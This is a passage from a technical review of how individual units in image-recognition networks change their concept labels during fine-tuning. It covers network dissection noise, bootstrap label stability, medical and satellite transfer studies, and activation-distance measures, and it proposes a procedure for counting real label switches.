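This is the closest test of the proposed mechanism, although the networks had only one hidden layer and separate output weights for each task. It also suggests that the eight conv5 units without a clear pattern might have been nearly idle before fine-tuning, since training should use such units for a new concept that resembles none of the old ones. If so, their IoU scores before fine-tuning should have been low, which the researchers could check.

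Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, studied a related question mathematically, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Many different weights may solve a new task, and they worked out which solution requires the smallest total change from the pretrained weights. The cost for each unit depends on the size of its weights before and after, and on the correlation

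$$\rho = \langle \theta_{\text{before}}, \theta_{\text{after}} \rangle$$

where $\theta$ is the unit's list of incoming weights, scaled to length 1. A unit that keeps looking for exactly the same pattern has $\rho = 1$, and one that moves to an unrelated pattern has $\rho = 0$. The unit in the invented example has $\rho = 0.74$. Other things being equal, a higher $\rho$ makes a solution cheaper, so the cheapest solutions favour new patterns close to the old ones.

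Lippl and Lindsey's simulations support this. When the new task needed patterns with a correlation of 0.9 with the old ones, fine-tuned networks generalised better than networks trained only on the new task. The benefit disappeared if the new patterns also needed much smaller weights than the old ones. The main gap in the argument is that it assumes gradient descent minimises the change in weights. This is only an approximation, which they use because it makes the mathematics manageable.

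### Do old features survive in larger networks?

The mechanism also requires some of the old weights to persist through long fine-tuning. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues found early evidence of this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They split ImageNet's classes at random into two halves, trained an eight-layer network on one half, copied some of its layers into a new network, and fine-tuned the new network on the other half. Even after 450,000 iterations of fine-tuning, it was on average 1.6% more accurate than a network trained only on the second half. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because networks trained twice on the same half hardly improved.

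Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured how far a network's weights move during fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on another set of photographs, its weights were a distance of 165 from their starting point. Two networks trained on the same photographs from random weights were 815 apart. Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned networks produced a network that was just as accurate, whereas averaging two networks trained from scratch produced a much worse one.

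Averaging is unlikely to work unless units with the same number do similar things in both networks. This suggests unit 15 might well become a waterfall detector again if someone repeated the fine-tuning, though nobody compared the labels of individual units here.

Other evidence cited for feature reuse is weaker. Zhou and colleagues say their fine-tuned networks converged faster because they reused features, but Neyshabur and colleagues found that pretraining speeds up training even when there are no recognisable features to reuse. They cut the images for the new task into blocks and shuffled the blocks, in the extreme case pixel by pixel. For photographs and clip art, smaller blocks reduced pretraining's accuracy advantage, as expected if that advantage came from reused features. But pretrained networks still learned about as quickly as before, while networks with random starting weights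 became much slower.

Higher accuracy after pretraining doesn't prove that a network reused its old features, at least in vision transformers. Attention maps determine how much information each image patch takes from the others. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) copied only these maps from a pretrained network and let a new network learn its features from random weights. The new network reached 85.1% on ImageNet, compared with 85.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 83.0% for training from scratch. A version that learned to imitate the maps matched fine-tuning, although its features differed significantly from those of the pretrained network. Both versions did worse than fine-tuning on images that differed from the training data.

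Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) later found limits to this result in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*. They tried the method with 20 pretrained networks from 11 families. It helped in seven, but in the other four it gave lower accuracy than training from scratch unless the new network had the same architectural components as the pretrained one.

Qin and colleagues also copied only the weights of the MLP blocks, which process each patch separately, and then fine-tuned the whole network. This raised accuracy by 3.9 to 11.7 points across the three networks they tested. So pretrained weights that compute features are useful in themselves, even if attention accounts for part of the benefit of pretraining. AlexNet has no attention maps, so the alternative that Li and colleagues found doesn't apply to it directly.

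### Could the earlier layers explain the resemblance?

Fine-tuning may also leave conv1 to conv4 mostly unchanged. The conv5 units would then detect their new concepts from the same colours, textures and simple shapes as their old ones. A unit's old and new concepts would often share some of these features even if training assigned the new concepts to units at random.

Yosinski and colleagues' results make this plausible. When they froze the copied layers instead of fine-tuning them, the first two layers worked almost perfectly for the new classes, and the third only slightly worse. Accuracy fell more when they froze four or more layers. Up to layer 5, the drop was mainly because freezing separated layers that had adapted to each other. The evidence is that the same problem occurred when the classes stayed the same. In layers 6 and 7, the main problem was instead that the features were too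 specific to the old classes.

However, both halves of ImageNet contain dogs, cats and many other similar classes, so the change in training data was smaller than the one from ImageNet to Places365. With larger changes, less of the network stays the same. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on chest X-rays and used centered kernel alignment to compare each layer's features before and after. The similarity was 0.62 in the first layer, 0.19 in the second-to-last group of layers and 0.05 in the last.

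*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) also found that features in a ResNet-50 stayed similar except in the final layers. With more training data, the changes extended to earlier layers. Places365 is large, so conv3 and conv4 of the fine-tuned AlexNet may have changed considerably, but the published results for conv5 don't show whether they did.

Both explanations can be true, since a leftover weight for white keeps a unit responding to white only if its input from conv4 still signals white. But the explanations predict different results for the shuffled control. If stable earlier layers were the whole explanation, a unit's old concept would resemble another unit's new concept as often as its own. If training selects units that already respond to the new concept, a unit's old and new concepts should be more similar than the shuffled pairs.

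Researchers could test this more directly with only the original ImageNet network. They could measure how strongly each dog unit responds to waterfalls before fine-tuning and check whether unit 15 already ranks near the top. Repeating this for all 117 changed units would show how well a unit's responses before fine-tuning predict its later concept.

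## How can a real change in a unit be told from noise in its label?

Unit 15's label changed from "dog" to "waterfall", and the images that activated it most changed too, so the unit must have changed. For most of the other 116 units that changed label in that experiment, the new label is the only published evidence of a change. That is weak evidence on its own because network dissection labels a unit with the highest-scoring of more than a thousand concepts. The scores are imprecise, so the label can change even when the unit hardly does.

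### How labels change when units hardly do

A unit's label can change even when the unit barely does, and the simplest cause is a near tie between two concepts. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), which extends network dissection to combinations such as "cat or dog", reports that the best single concept for each unit of an image classifier had an average IoU of 0.059. Scores this low leave little room between the best concept, the runner-up and the 0.04 cut-off. The paper also reports that 31% of 128 randomly chosen units responded to at least some unrelated concepts. If two unrelated concepts are nearly tied, a tiny shift in their scores can make the unit appear to have learned something completely different.

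A unit can also seem to lose its concept when noise pushes its measured score below the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.04, the unit's true score is 0.041, and measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.003. The measured score would then fall below the cut-off about 37% of the time.

Recalculating the activation threshold at each checkpoint causes errors in both directions. As in the example of dogs and horses, a unit can lose mask pixels on its old concept without responding to that concept any less. If all its activations shrank a hundredfold, its mask and label would stay the same, although the unit might hardly affect the network any more.

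If Broden has no label for what a unit detects, the unit gets whichever label overlaps best. A unit that detects the corners of rooms, one of the missing concepts that Zhou and colleagues mention, might match "wall", "ceiling" and "floor" about equally well. Its label could then switch among the three while the unit still detected corners.

A concept's size limits the IoU a mask can reach, which affects how soon a label changes. In the earlier invented example, roads cover 40,000 pixels and cars 8,000, so a mask of 10,000 pixels can score at most 0.25 for "road". Suppose this mask moves gradually from roads to cars.

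| Mask pixels on roads | Mask pixels on cars | IoU for road | IoU for car | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | Road |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.190 | 0.125 | Road |
| 7,000 | 3,000 | 0.163 | 0.200 | Car |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.042 | 0.800 | Car |

The label switches to "car" when only about 26% of the mask has moved. In the opposite direction, the label would stay "car" until about 74% had moved to roads. Counting label switches therefore detects shifts towards small concepts earlier than shifts towards large ones.

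### How often a near tie looks like a switch

An invented example shows how much damage near ties can do. A unit has a true score of 0.051 for "horse" and 0.050 for "cow", and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.003. The difference between the two measured scores then has a standard deviation of 0.003 × √2, or 0.0042, which is four times the true difference. The chance that "cow" wins is

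$$P(\text{cow wins}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{0.051 - 0.050}{0.003\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(-0.236) \approx 0.41$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. So the wrong label wins about 41% of the time. The unit appears to switch between two checkpoints if the wrong label wins at exactly one of them, which has a probability of 2 × 0.41 × 0.59, or about 48%. An unchanged unit would thus seem to change almost every other time.

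The error depends on the concept, and for rare concepts it is probably larger than 0.003. An IoU of 0.05 would have an error of 0.003 if the union of mask and concept consisted of about 5,300 independent observations. The union contains far more pixels than that, but neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so the number of images matters more. Broden has an average of 491 images per object and only 38 per scene, though the union also includes images where the unit fires on something else.

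Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on such errors. For IoU, the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of images in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. They also show that the risk of choosing the wrong concept depends on how far the best concept's true score leads the others. If that lead is half as large, about four times as many images are needed for the same certainty.

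The 48% figure assumes that the errors at the two checkpoints are independent. This overstates the problem for the AlexNet experiments, which used the same Broden images throughout. An unchanged unit would have got identical scores at both checkpoints, so its label couldn't have switched, even if the choice of images had made that label wrong. However, every iteration changes the weights a little, which can be enough to reverse a near tie. If the errors at the two checkpoints had a correlation of 0.9, the chance of a false switch in the example would be about 14%.

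### How much labels depend on the probe images

Yan and colleagues also measured how often labels change when the probe images change. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from the probe dataset and labelled every unit on each one. Each sample is as large as the original dataset, but its images are drawn at random with replacement, so some occur several times and others not at all.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | ConvNeXt-Base |
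|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection: share of samples in which the most common label wins | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Network dissection: labels needed to cover 90% of samples | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |
| CLIP-Dissect: share of samples in which the most common label wins | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of samples | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |

These figures give a range for how often two samples would give the same unit different labels. If the most common label appears in a share $p$ of the samples, two samples give the same label with a probability between $p^2$ and $p$. With network dissection, a ResNet-50 unit would therefore get different labels from two samples 21% to 37% of the time on average. For ConvNeXt the range is 72% to 92%, so a history of single labels would mean very little in that network.

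Yan and colleagues didn't test AlexNet. If its units had near ties as often as those of ResNet-50, a fair number of the 117 label changes during fine-tuning could have come from very small changes in the units. The shared probe images would have reduced this number by an unknown amount.

Yan and colleagues propose giving each unit a set of labels that together won at least 95 of the 100 samples, instead of a single label. They prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept, assuming that this concept is on the list of candidates and leads all others by a fixed margin. The proof therefore offers no protection when the right concept is missing from the list, and very little when concepts are nearly tied. A stable label can also be wrong, because the bootstrap only tests whether the label depends on the particular images in the sample.

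### Did people agree with the labels?

Zhou and colleagues had people compare AlexNet's automatic unit labels with human descriptions. Three people first wrote a short phrase for each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most. Other raters checked these phrases, and the comparison used the 194 conv5 units whose phrases they accepted. Raters then saw fifteen images with highlighted patches and either the human phrase or the automatic label, and voted on whether it described most of the patches.

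| Kind of unit in conv5 | Units | Positive votes for human phrases | Positive votes for network dissection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| All | 194 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels were worse in the other layers, falling to 37% positive votes in conv1. In conv5 they did better than the human phrases only for scenes, a group of just 21 units.

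A switch from one label to another is therefore stronger evidence of a real change in the unit when both labels are objects, because object labels are fairly reliable. Unit 15's intermediate label, "crystalline", is a texture, and raters rejected most texture labels in this layer, so the switches to and from it are weaker evidence.

Even the 71% may be too high, because raters who see only the images that activate a unit can't tell whether a label is too broad. They would probably accept "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs, since every image they see shows an animal. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* demonstrates this weakness by testing 18 scoring methods on the correct concept for each unit, after either removing half of the concept's labels at random or adding as many false ones. A useful score should fall in both cases. The share of strongly activating images that contain the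 concept, which is close to what the raters judged, never fell when false labels were added. IoU passed both tests, falling for 93.6% of units when labels were missing and for 99.8% when there were extra ones.

On units whose concept was already known, such as the output units of a classifier, a simple correlation between activation and concept separated right labels from wrong ones better than IoU did (0.88 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect). The researchers think this is because IoU reduces activations to "on" or "off", which discards information, and because no single threshold works well for all units.

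### How the activation threshold affects the label

Loosening the threshold changed the labels of the units for paintings and horses to "brown", partly because a larger mask raises the highest IoU a colour can reach. For a colour of average coverage, this limit rises from 0.055 to 0.44 when the mask grows from 0.5% to 4% of pixels. Zhou and colleagues chose the tight threshold because it reveals specific concepts, but "brown" also correctly described the units' weaker responses.

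La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's activations into five ranges from weakest to strongest and labelled each range separately. They found that changing the threshold alters both individual labels and which kinds of label are common. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that the weaker ranges also matter for a network's predictions. A unit could therefore change in ways that affect the network while its strongest 0.5% of activations, and the label based on them, stayed the same.

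Some labels may not reflect learning. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), the weakest activations of most units in trained networks got similar labels, often combinations of colours and backgrounds such as "sky or blue". In networks with random weights, all activations, including the strongest, got labels of this kind. The paper calls them default labels. If a unit's label changes to a colour during fine-tuning, the unit may have stopped matching its old concept without learning a new one.

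### Confirming labels on new images

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, tested unit labels on images that had not been used to choose them. They fine-tuned an InceptionV3 on ten kinds of scene and labelled the 64 units of a late layer, where each unit has one activation per image instead of a map. For each unit, a program searched a Wikipedia-based concept hierarchy for a description that fitted the images that activated the unit strongly (at least 80% of its maximum) but not those that activated it weakly (at most 20%).

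The researchers retrieved up to 100 images from Google for each label. In the first test, run on four-fifths of the images, a label passed if at least 80% of those images activated its unit. Of the 64 labels, 32 passed. The researchers tested these 32 on the remaining images with the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether activations for images of the unit's own concept rank higher than those for other concepts by more than chance would explain. At the usual 5% level, 29 passed.

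The second test was necessary because some units respond to almost anything. Unit 28, labelled "cars", responded to 97.5% of the car images but also to 73% of the images retrieved for other labels, and it failed the second test (p = 0.27). With 32 tests at the 5% level, one or two labels could easily pass by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests (0.05/32) to account for this would leave 26 confirmed labels.

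*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* finds that testing a label on images of its concept favours labels that are too specific, which is the opposite bias to the human ratings. A unit that responds to all pets, for example, passes as a "cat" unit because cat images do activate it. It therefore makes sense to use both this test and one that starts from the images that activate the unit.

### Measuring noise across checkpoints

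*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) is the study that deals most directly with noise between checkpoints. Wilam followed the neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model trained on program code, through 59 training checkpoints and compared them with those in two untrained copies of the model. The concepts were elements of Python, such as the "for" loop.

For each concept, Wilam generated three sets of prompts. The first contains the concept, e.g. a "for" loop. The second contains the same word in another role, for instance in a comment, and the third is ordinary code. An activation $x$ is first rescaled to

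$$z = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the neuron's average and standard deviation at similar positions in ordinary code. The neuron's score is its average $z$ on the first set minus its average on the second. The scores of all 147,456 neurons form the concept's profile.

To measure noise, Wilam generated the first two sets twice, with the same basic code patterns in different surroundings, and calculated the distance between the two resulting profiles:

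$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the profiles, which is 1 if they have the same shape. This distance is the unit of noise. Between checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart, the typical profile moved by 8.56 noise units at the start of training and by 3.56 after about 20,000 steps. Changes over 1,000 steps were therefore larger than the noise for nearly every concept, and Wilam could date a change only as precisely as the spacing of the checkpoints allowed.

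Before interpreting any profile, Wilam checked whether the method would find one where none existed. One check shuffled the prompts between the first two sets, and another compared two halves of the same set. For all 31 concepts tested, the real profile was at least six times as large as the 95th percentile of these false profiles.

Several of the results carry over to network dissection:

- Agreement between samples doesn't prove that training produced a response. Profiles from the two sets of prompts had a similarity of about 0.98 in the trained model, but it was already 0.71 in the untrained ones.
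- The mix of prompts matters more than the particular prompts. Changing how often the prompts had certain properties moved the typical profile by 2.34 noise units. Likewise, bootstrap samples from Broden can't reveal errors that come from Broden's own mix of images.
- A scale that changes during training can reverse a trend. The overall response grew for 144 of 169 concepts when measured in the neurons' own standard deviations, but shrank for 148 in raw activations, because the standard deviations shrank too. An activation threshold recalculated at each checkpoint is also a moving scale.

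The noise unit is somewhat too small, since the two sets of prompts share their basic code patterns. Wilam therefore calculated error ranges by resampling the patterns. The noise unit also describes a whole profile, so it can't show whether the change in one neuron is real. So far the evidence comes from a single model.

### A procedure for counting switches

For a unit in an image-recognition network, these checks suggest the following procedure.

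1. Save checkpoints at intervals that grow during training, starting with the untrained network, because units change fastest early on. If each interval ends at 1.25 times the previous iteration, the spacing Wilam used for later checkpoints, 27 checkpoints cover iterations 1,000 to 300,000. At the start of fine-tuning, the intervals should become short again.

2. Store the score of every concept, as Khan and colleagues do to place units on their map. For AlexNet's conv5 this is 256 × 1,197 numbers, or about 1.2 megabytes per checkpoint. The average activation on each concept is also worth storing, since it doesn't depend on a threshold.

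3. Resample the probe images about 100 times, and use the same samples at every checkpoint so that shared errors cancel out in comparisons. The network has to process each image only once per checkpoint. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests with CLIP-Dissect, 100 samples added only about 30% to the running time. The list of changed units should also be similar from sample to sample. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), which tests claims about neurons in language models, treats an average IoU below 0.7 between such lists as a warning sign. Two lists of 100 units would need to share at least 83 to reach 0.7.

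4. Keep the old label until another concept leads it by a minimum amount. In the horse and cow example, a minimum lead of 0.01 reduces the chance of a false switch between two checkpoints from 48% to about 1%. Over 50 further checkpoints, the chance of at least one false switch would still be about 36%. It falls below 1% if the new concept must also keep its lead at two checkpoints in a row. The disadvantage is that 0.01 is a lot when the average winning score is 0.059, so this rule will miss some real switches. The resampled scores show how large the lead needs to be for each pair of concepts.

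5. Run the control that the AlexNet experiments lacked, in which a copy of the network continues training on the old dataset, and count its switches by the same rule. If 60 units switched in this control and 117 during fine-tuning (the 60 is invented), the new dataset would account for roughly 57 switches.

6. Repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds, which change the order of the images and the starting weights of the new final layer. A switch that happens in most runs but rarely in the control is unlikely to be noise.

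7. Confirm the remaining switches on fresh images. The highest of many imprecise scores is usually too high, because a lucky error helps a concept to win, and only new images can correct for this. For unit 15, one would collect new photographs of dogs and waterfalls and show them to the network before and after fine-tuning. If the switch is real, the unit's response to waterfalls should rise relative to its response to dogs. White dogs should form a separate group, because the unit may still respond to them.

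## What happens when the new task is further from the old one?

ImageNet and Places have different classes, but both consist of more than a million everyday photographs. Many people fine-tune networks on much smaller sets of medical scans or satellite images. The few studies of networks fine-tuned on medical images suggest that object detectors become fewer and that textures and colours make up a larger share of the labels. However, most of this evidence comes from labelling units with everyday photographs, which can show what a network has lost but little of what it has learned.

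### Retinal images

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet, to classify images of the retina by signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The network reached an accuracy of 72.77%. They labelled its units at epochs 0, 5 and 29 and placed them on Concept-Monitor's map, using Broden as both the probe dataset and the list of words.

The number of object and scene detectors in the last block of layers fell during fine-tuning, while the number of texture and material detectors held steady or rose. By epoch 29, most of the labelled units were texture units. Khan and colleagues had expected this, because the signs of the disease include small dots.

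These counts don't show that object detectors turned into texture detectors. Textures would make up a larger share of the remaining labels even if object units had only lost their labels and no unit had learned to detect textures. The example images don't show this either, because they come from the best-matching units at each epoch, which may not be the same units.

Khan and colleagues also found that the average distance between two units on the map fell from 0.735 to 0.726, which they take as further evidence that the units became less diverse. But this fall of 0.009, or 1.2%, comes from a single run with no error range, and it could easily be due to chance. For comparison, the anchor distance, a different measure on the same kind of map, varied by about 0.007 between standard ResNet-18 runs.

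An average over all pairs can also hide large changes in some units. The last block of a ResNet-34 has 512 units, which form 130,816 pairs. If 57 of these units moved to a single point and all other distances stayed the same on average, the overall average would also fall by 1.2%. The small fall could therefore reflect no real change or a large change in a ninth of the units. Even a real fall wouldn't prove that units had come to share concepts, because units that match every word poorly also end up close together on this map.

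### What everyday photographs can show about a medical network

Broden contains no retinal images. A unit that had learned to detect tiny bleeds in the retina might get the label "dotted", because dotted fabric is the closest match among the probe images. A unit that had stopped detecting dogs and now responded weakly to any fine pattern might get the same label. The labels can show that both units no longer detect objects, but not which one had learned to detect bleeds.

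Medical probe images would help, but network dissection requires someone to outline every concept in them first, as *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) points out. CLIP-Dissect avoids this work, but its labels depend on CLIP, which was trained mostly on everyday pictures and their captions.

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) replaces CLIP with Mammo-CLIP, a pair of networks trained on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and radiology reports. It uses a list of 763 concepts, about half of them from mammography, compiled with the help of two radiologists. It compares a convolutional network trained on ImageNet with the same network after further training on mammograms.

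The result depended on the probe images and the labeller. With mammograms as the probe images, the network had more concepts after the further training. With 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ordinary CLIP, it had more concepts before that training, including more mammography concepts, although none of the photographs were mammograms. Mammography labels based on such photographs can't mean much, and they show how misleading a labelling method can be outside its domain.

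The mammogram comparison also has a flaw. Salahuddin and colleagues labelled each network with its own image–text pair. For the ImageNet network, they paired the network itself with a text network trained on biomedical writing, and apparently nobody had trained the two to match images with text. This may partly explain why they found so few concepts in the ImageNet network. When they added ImageNet photographs to the mammograms, no category of concept passed the cut-off with this pair.

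### Mammography networks before and after fine-tuning

Salahuddin and colleagues' next comparison is fairer because it uses the same labeller and the same mammograms before and after fine-tuning. They started from the network already trained on mammograms, fine-tuned copies of it for separate tasks, and counted the distinct task-related concepts in an early, a middle and a late layer.

| Fine-tuning task | Change in concepts related to the task |
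|---|---|
| Detecting masses | Little change |
| Rating breast density | Slightly fewer in the middle and last layers |
| Detecting suspicious calcifications (calcium deposits) | More in the middle and last layers |

A concept counted only if its score reached a cut-off, which for both networks was the higher of their two average scores for the layer. Fine-tuning raised the averages, so this rule favoured the fine-tuned networks. The rule may partly explain the increase in calcification concepts, but density concepts fell slightly despite it.

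In the last layer of the network fine-tuned on calcifications, seven calcification concepts appeared and three disappeared. Most of the new ones, such as "eggshell calcification" and "skin calcification", describe harmless deposits. One of the lost concepts was "amorphous calcification", which can be a sign of cancer. This is surprising because the network was trained to find suspicious deposits. The radiologists suggest that harmless deposits are sometimes larger and denser, which makes them easier to see.

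The labels may not be precise enough to support such distinctions, however. All five top concepts for unit 242 of the original mammography network contained the word "calcification". One was "stable calcification", which nobody can recognise in a single image because it means a deposit hasn't changed over time. Another was "secretory calcification", which was absent from the images that activated the unit most. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the method sometimes responds to a keyword rather than the whole phrase. If so, several calcification concepts would have nearly equal scores for many units, and a change of label from "amorphous" to "eggshell" could be noise.

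The labels are more reliable for broader distinctions. The original mammography network lacked 54 distinct mammography concepts from the list, 24 of which belong to ultrasound or MRI scans and wouldn't be visible in a mammogram.

Specialists or a language model can also name the units. *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) used network dissection to find the mammogram patches that activate each unit, and had experts identify what the patches showed. *MedSAE* (2025) labels features in a medical image–text network by having a medical language model describe the images that activate them, because a robust list of medical concepts is hard to construct. Either approach could be used before and after fine-tuning, provided that the expert or model naming the units isn't told which network they come from.

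### Vision transformers fine-tuned on birds and blood cells

*From Colors to Classes* fine-tunes vision transformers on either birds or blood cells, which allows a comparison between a near and a distant task. Birds are common in ordinary training data, while microscope images of blood cells look unlike anything in it.

Fine-tuning on blood-cell images shifted the labels more than fine-tuning on birds did. The share of labels for colours and textures rose, while the share for objects, activities and natural things such as animals fell, similar to the retinal case. Fine-tuning on birds also increased the share for colours, but the share for natural things grew only slightly on average.

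The networks changed by different amounts, which the average doesn't show. On birds, DINOv2, which had learned from 142 million unlabelled images, barely changed and reached the highest accuracy (87%). CLIP's late layers shifted strongly towards natural things, but CLIP reached only 80%. Both used the same learning rate, so the learning rate can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that DINOv2 already had suitable features. How far a new task is from the old one therefore depends on what the network has already learned, as well as on how the images look.

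The blood-cell result has the same main weakness as the retinal one, because the probe images were again everyday photographs, from ImageNet and Broden. The cut-off was also the average score in each layer, so the number of labelled units would have stayed roughly constant even if fine-tuning had made every label in a layer less accurate.

### Satellite images and faces

No published study appears to have labeled a network's units before and after fine-tuning on satellite images. The nearest evidence is in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested unit labels in one ResNet-18 trained on satellite images and another trained on Places365. For each label, the researchers used an image generator to make new pictures of the concept and measured how many activated the unit more strongly than 99% of the probe images did.

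| Labelling method | Satellite network | Places365 network |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 43.2% | 56.9% |
| WWW, another automatic method | 37.4% | 46.8% |
| Ji and colleagues' method | 75.5% | 84.4% |

All three methods did worse on the satellite network, but the labels may not be entirely to blame. The generated pictures differed clearly from real aerial views in perspective and texture, so a correctly labelled unit could have failed the test. (Ji and colleagues' own method also scores higher partly because it discards labels that do badly in this test.)

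Studies of face networks come closer to a before-and-after comparison, but none seems to follow the labels of individual units through fine-tuning. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) took five networks trained on objects and trained them further to tell faces from objects. Afterwards, 10–20% of the units in the final layer preferred faces, and fewer than 10% responded to features of both faces and objects. These percentages don't show what those units responded to before the further training.

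*FaceNet2ExpNet* (2016) studied a smaller change of task, from recognising people to recognising their expressions. The researchers averaged the faces that strongly activated a unit, and found that people could easily label these averages with names like "Anger" or "Happy". They also compared the distribution of an entropy score in each layer of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks, but this comparison doesn't show which units changed.

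A suitable vocabulary for faces already exists. *Interpreting Face Inference Models using Hierarchical Network Dissection* (Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas, 2021) compiled a "Face Dictionary" of facial concepts with sample images and matched units to those concepts. Applying this dictionary to a face network before and after fine-tuning would directly parallel the AlexNet experiments.

### Measuring change without labels

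Researchers can avoid the vocabulary problem by measuring how much a unit's activations change, without naming what it detects. In *An Empirical Study of Feature Dynamics During Fine-tuning*, Behzadi-Khormouji, De Roeck and Oramas did this with three convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned each network on 15-Scene (scenes), AwA2 (animals) and Fruits (fruit and vegetables on a white background). At successive epochs, they showed the same images to the original and fine-tuned networks and compared each unit's two activation maps.

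They used two measures of distance, both of which are 0 when the maps match:

- The partial-whitening shape metric treats each map as an arrow in a space with many dimensions and measures the angle between the two arrows. Before this, it partly evens out the variation in the maps, so that a few dominant patterns don't decide the result.
- Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of activations until it fits the other as closely as possible, and measures the difference that remains.

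The researchers report that the two measures generally agree, with an average correlation of 0.83. But the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.43. Since no correlation can exceed 1, a spread that wide around that average means at least one correlation was negative, so the measures must have disagreed about the trend in at least one case.

Early layers stayed closest to the original network and deeper layers moved furthest, as Neyshabur and colleagues had found with chest X-rays. In almost all layers, the distance grew as fine-tuning continued. It also differed between datasets:

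| Average distance from the original network | AwA2 | 15-Scene | Fruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.345 | 0.330 | 0.921 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.436 | 0.576 | 0.796 |
| ResNet50 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.749 |

These averages varied by only 0.02 to 0.04 between epochs, so most of the change had apparently happened by the first epochs measured. A study that labels units during fine-tuning would need several checkpoints within the first epoch to track this change.

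Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues conclude that the look of the images matters more than the task. Fruits caused the largest change, although it is an object recognition task like ImageNet, and its images look different from ImageNet's. 15-Scene is a different task, but its images look more like ImageNet's, and it caused less change.

This conclusion is doubtful because they trained on Fruits with a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate for the other two datasets. They used the Adam training algorithm, in which the size of each weight change depends mainly on the learning rate, so the higher rate alone could have changed the networks much more. All networks fine-tuned on Fruits reached at least 98% test accuracy, but this doesn't show that such large changes were necessary. Repeating the Fruits runs at 0.0001 would show whether the higher rate caused the larger changes.

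The comparison between AwA2 and 15-Scene doesn't have this problem. ImageNet contains many animals, and two of the three networks changed less on AwA2 than on 15-Scene. In VGG19 the two distances were almost equal.

### What single filters showed

Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues also visualised single filters. In each image of a class, they cut out the region where the filter was most active. They then averaged these regions, giving more weight to stronger activations. During fine-tuning, the averages changed little for animals but diverged from those of the original network for scenes and fruit.

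On Fruits, some filters first responded to the fruit and later also to the change of colour where it meets the white background. In ResNet50, the response of one filter in a middle layer shifted from the centre of an onion towards the background. The border of the background follows the fruit's outline, which can distinguish an onion from a raspberry, while the background itself is the same for every fruit. In VGG19, by contrast, two early filters kept responding to the same parts of a forest scene.

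These are a few examples rather than a count. An average for one class also shows only where in those images a filter is most active, not whether the filter responds more strongly to that class than to others, so it can't replace a label.

### Why activations and labels can change separately

A large distance doesn't imply a new label, and a new label doesn't imply a large distance. Consider two units and four kinds of image. For simplicity, each unit's label is the kind of image with the highest average activation, and the distance is the angle between the two lists of averages. (The numbers are invented.)

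| | Dog | Horse | Grass | Sky | Label | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A before | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Dog | |
| Unit A after | 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 | Dog | 35° |
| Unit B before | 5.1 | 5.0 | 1 | 1 | Dog | |
| Unit B after | 5.0 | 5.1 | 1 | 1 | Horse | 1° |

Unit A keeps its label although it has become much less specific. Unit B has hardly changed but gets a new label, because it matched dogs and horses almost equally well. Network dissection probably wouldn't detect the change in unit A either, because it leaves out the weaker activations that the distance includes.

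A distance measures how much a unit has changed but not what it now detects. It also depends on the images used to measure it. Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues measured each network on the dataset they had used to fine-tune it, so the figures for Fruits and AwA2 come from different images as well as different networks. The AlexNet experiments avoided this problem by using Broden throughout.

In the retinal case, measuring each unit's distance on both Broden and retinal images would help to distinguish units that lost a concept from units that learned a new one. A unit that had only stopped detecting dogs should change mainly on Broden, while one that had learned to detect signs of disease should also change on retinal images. Testing the second unit on retinal images with the signs of disease outlined would then show what it had learned.

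## Should single units be followed, or directions across many units?

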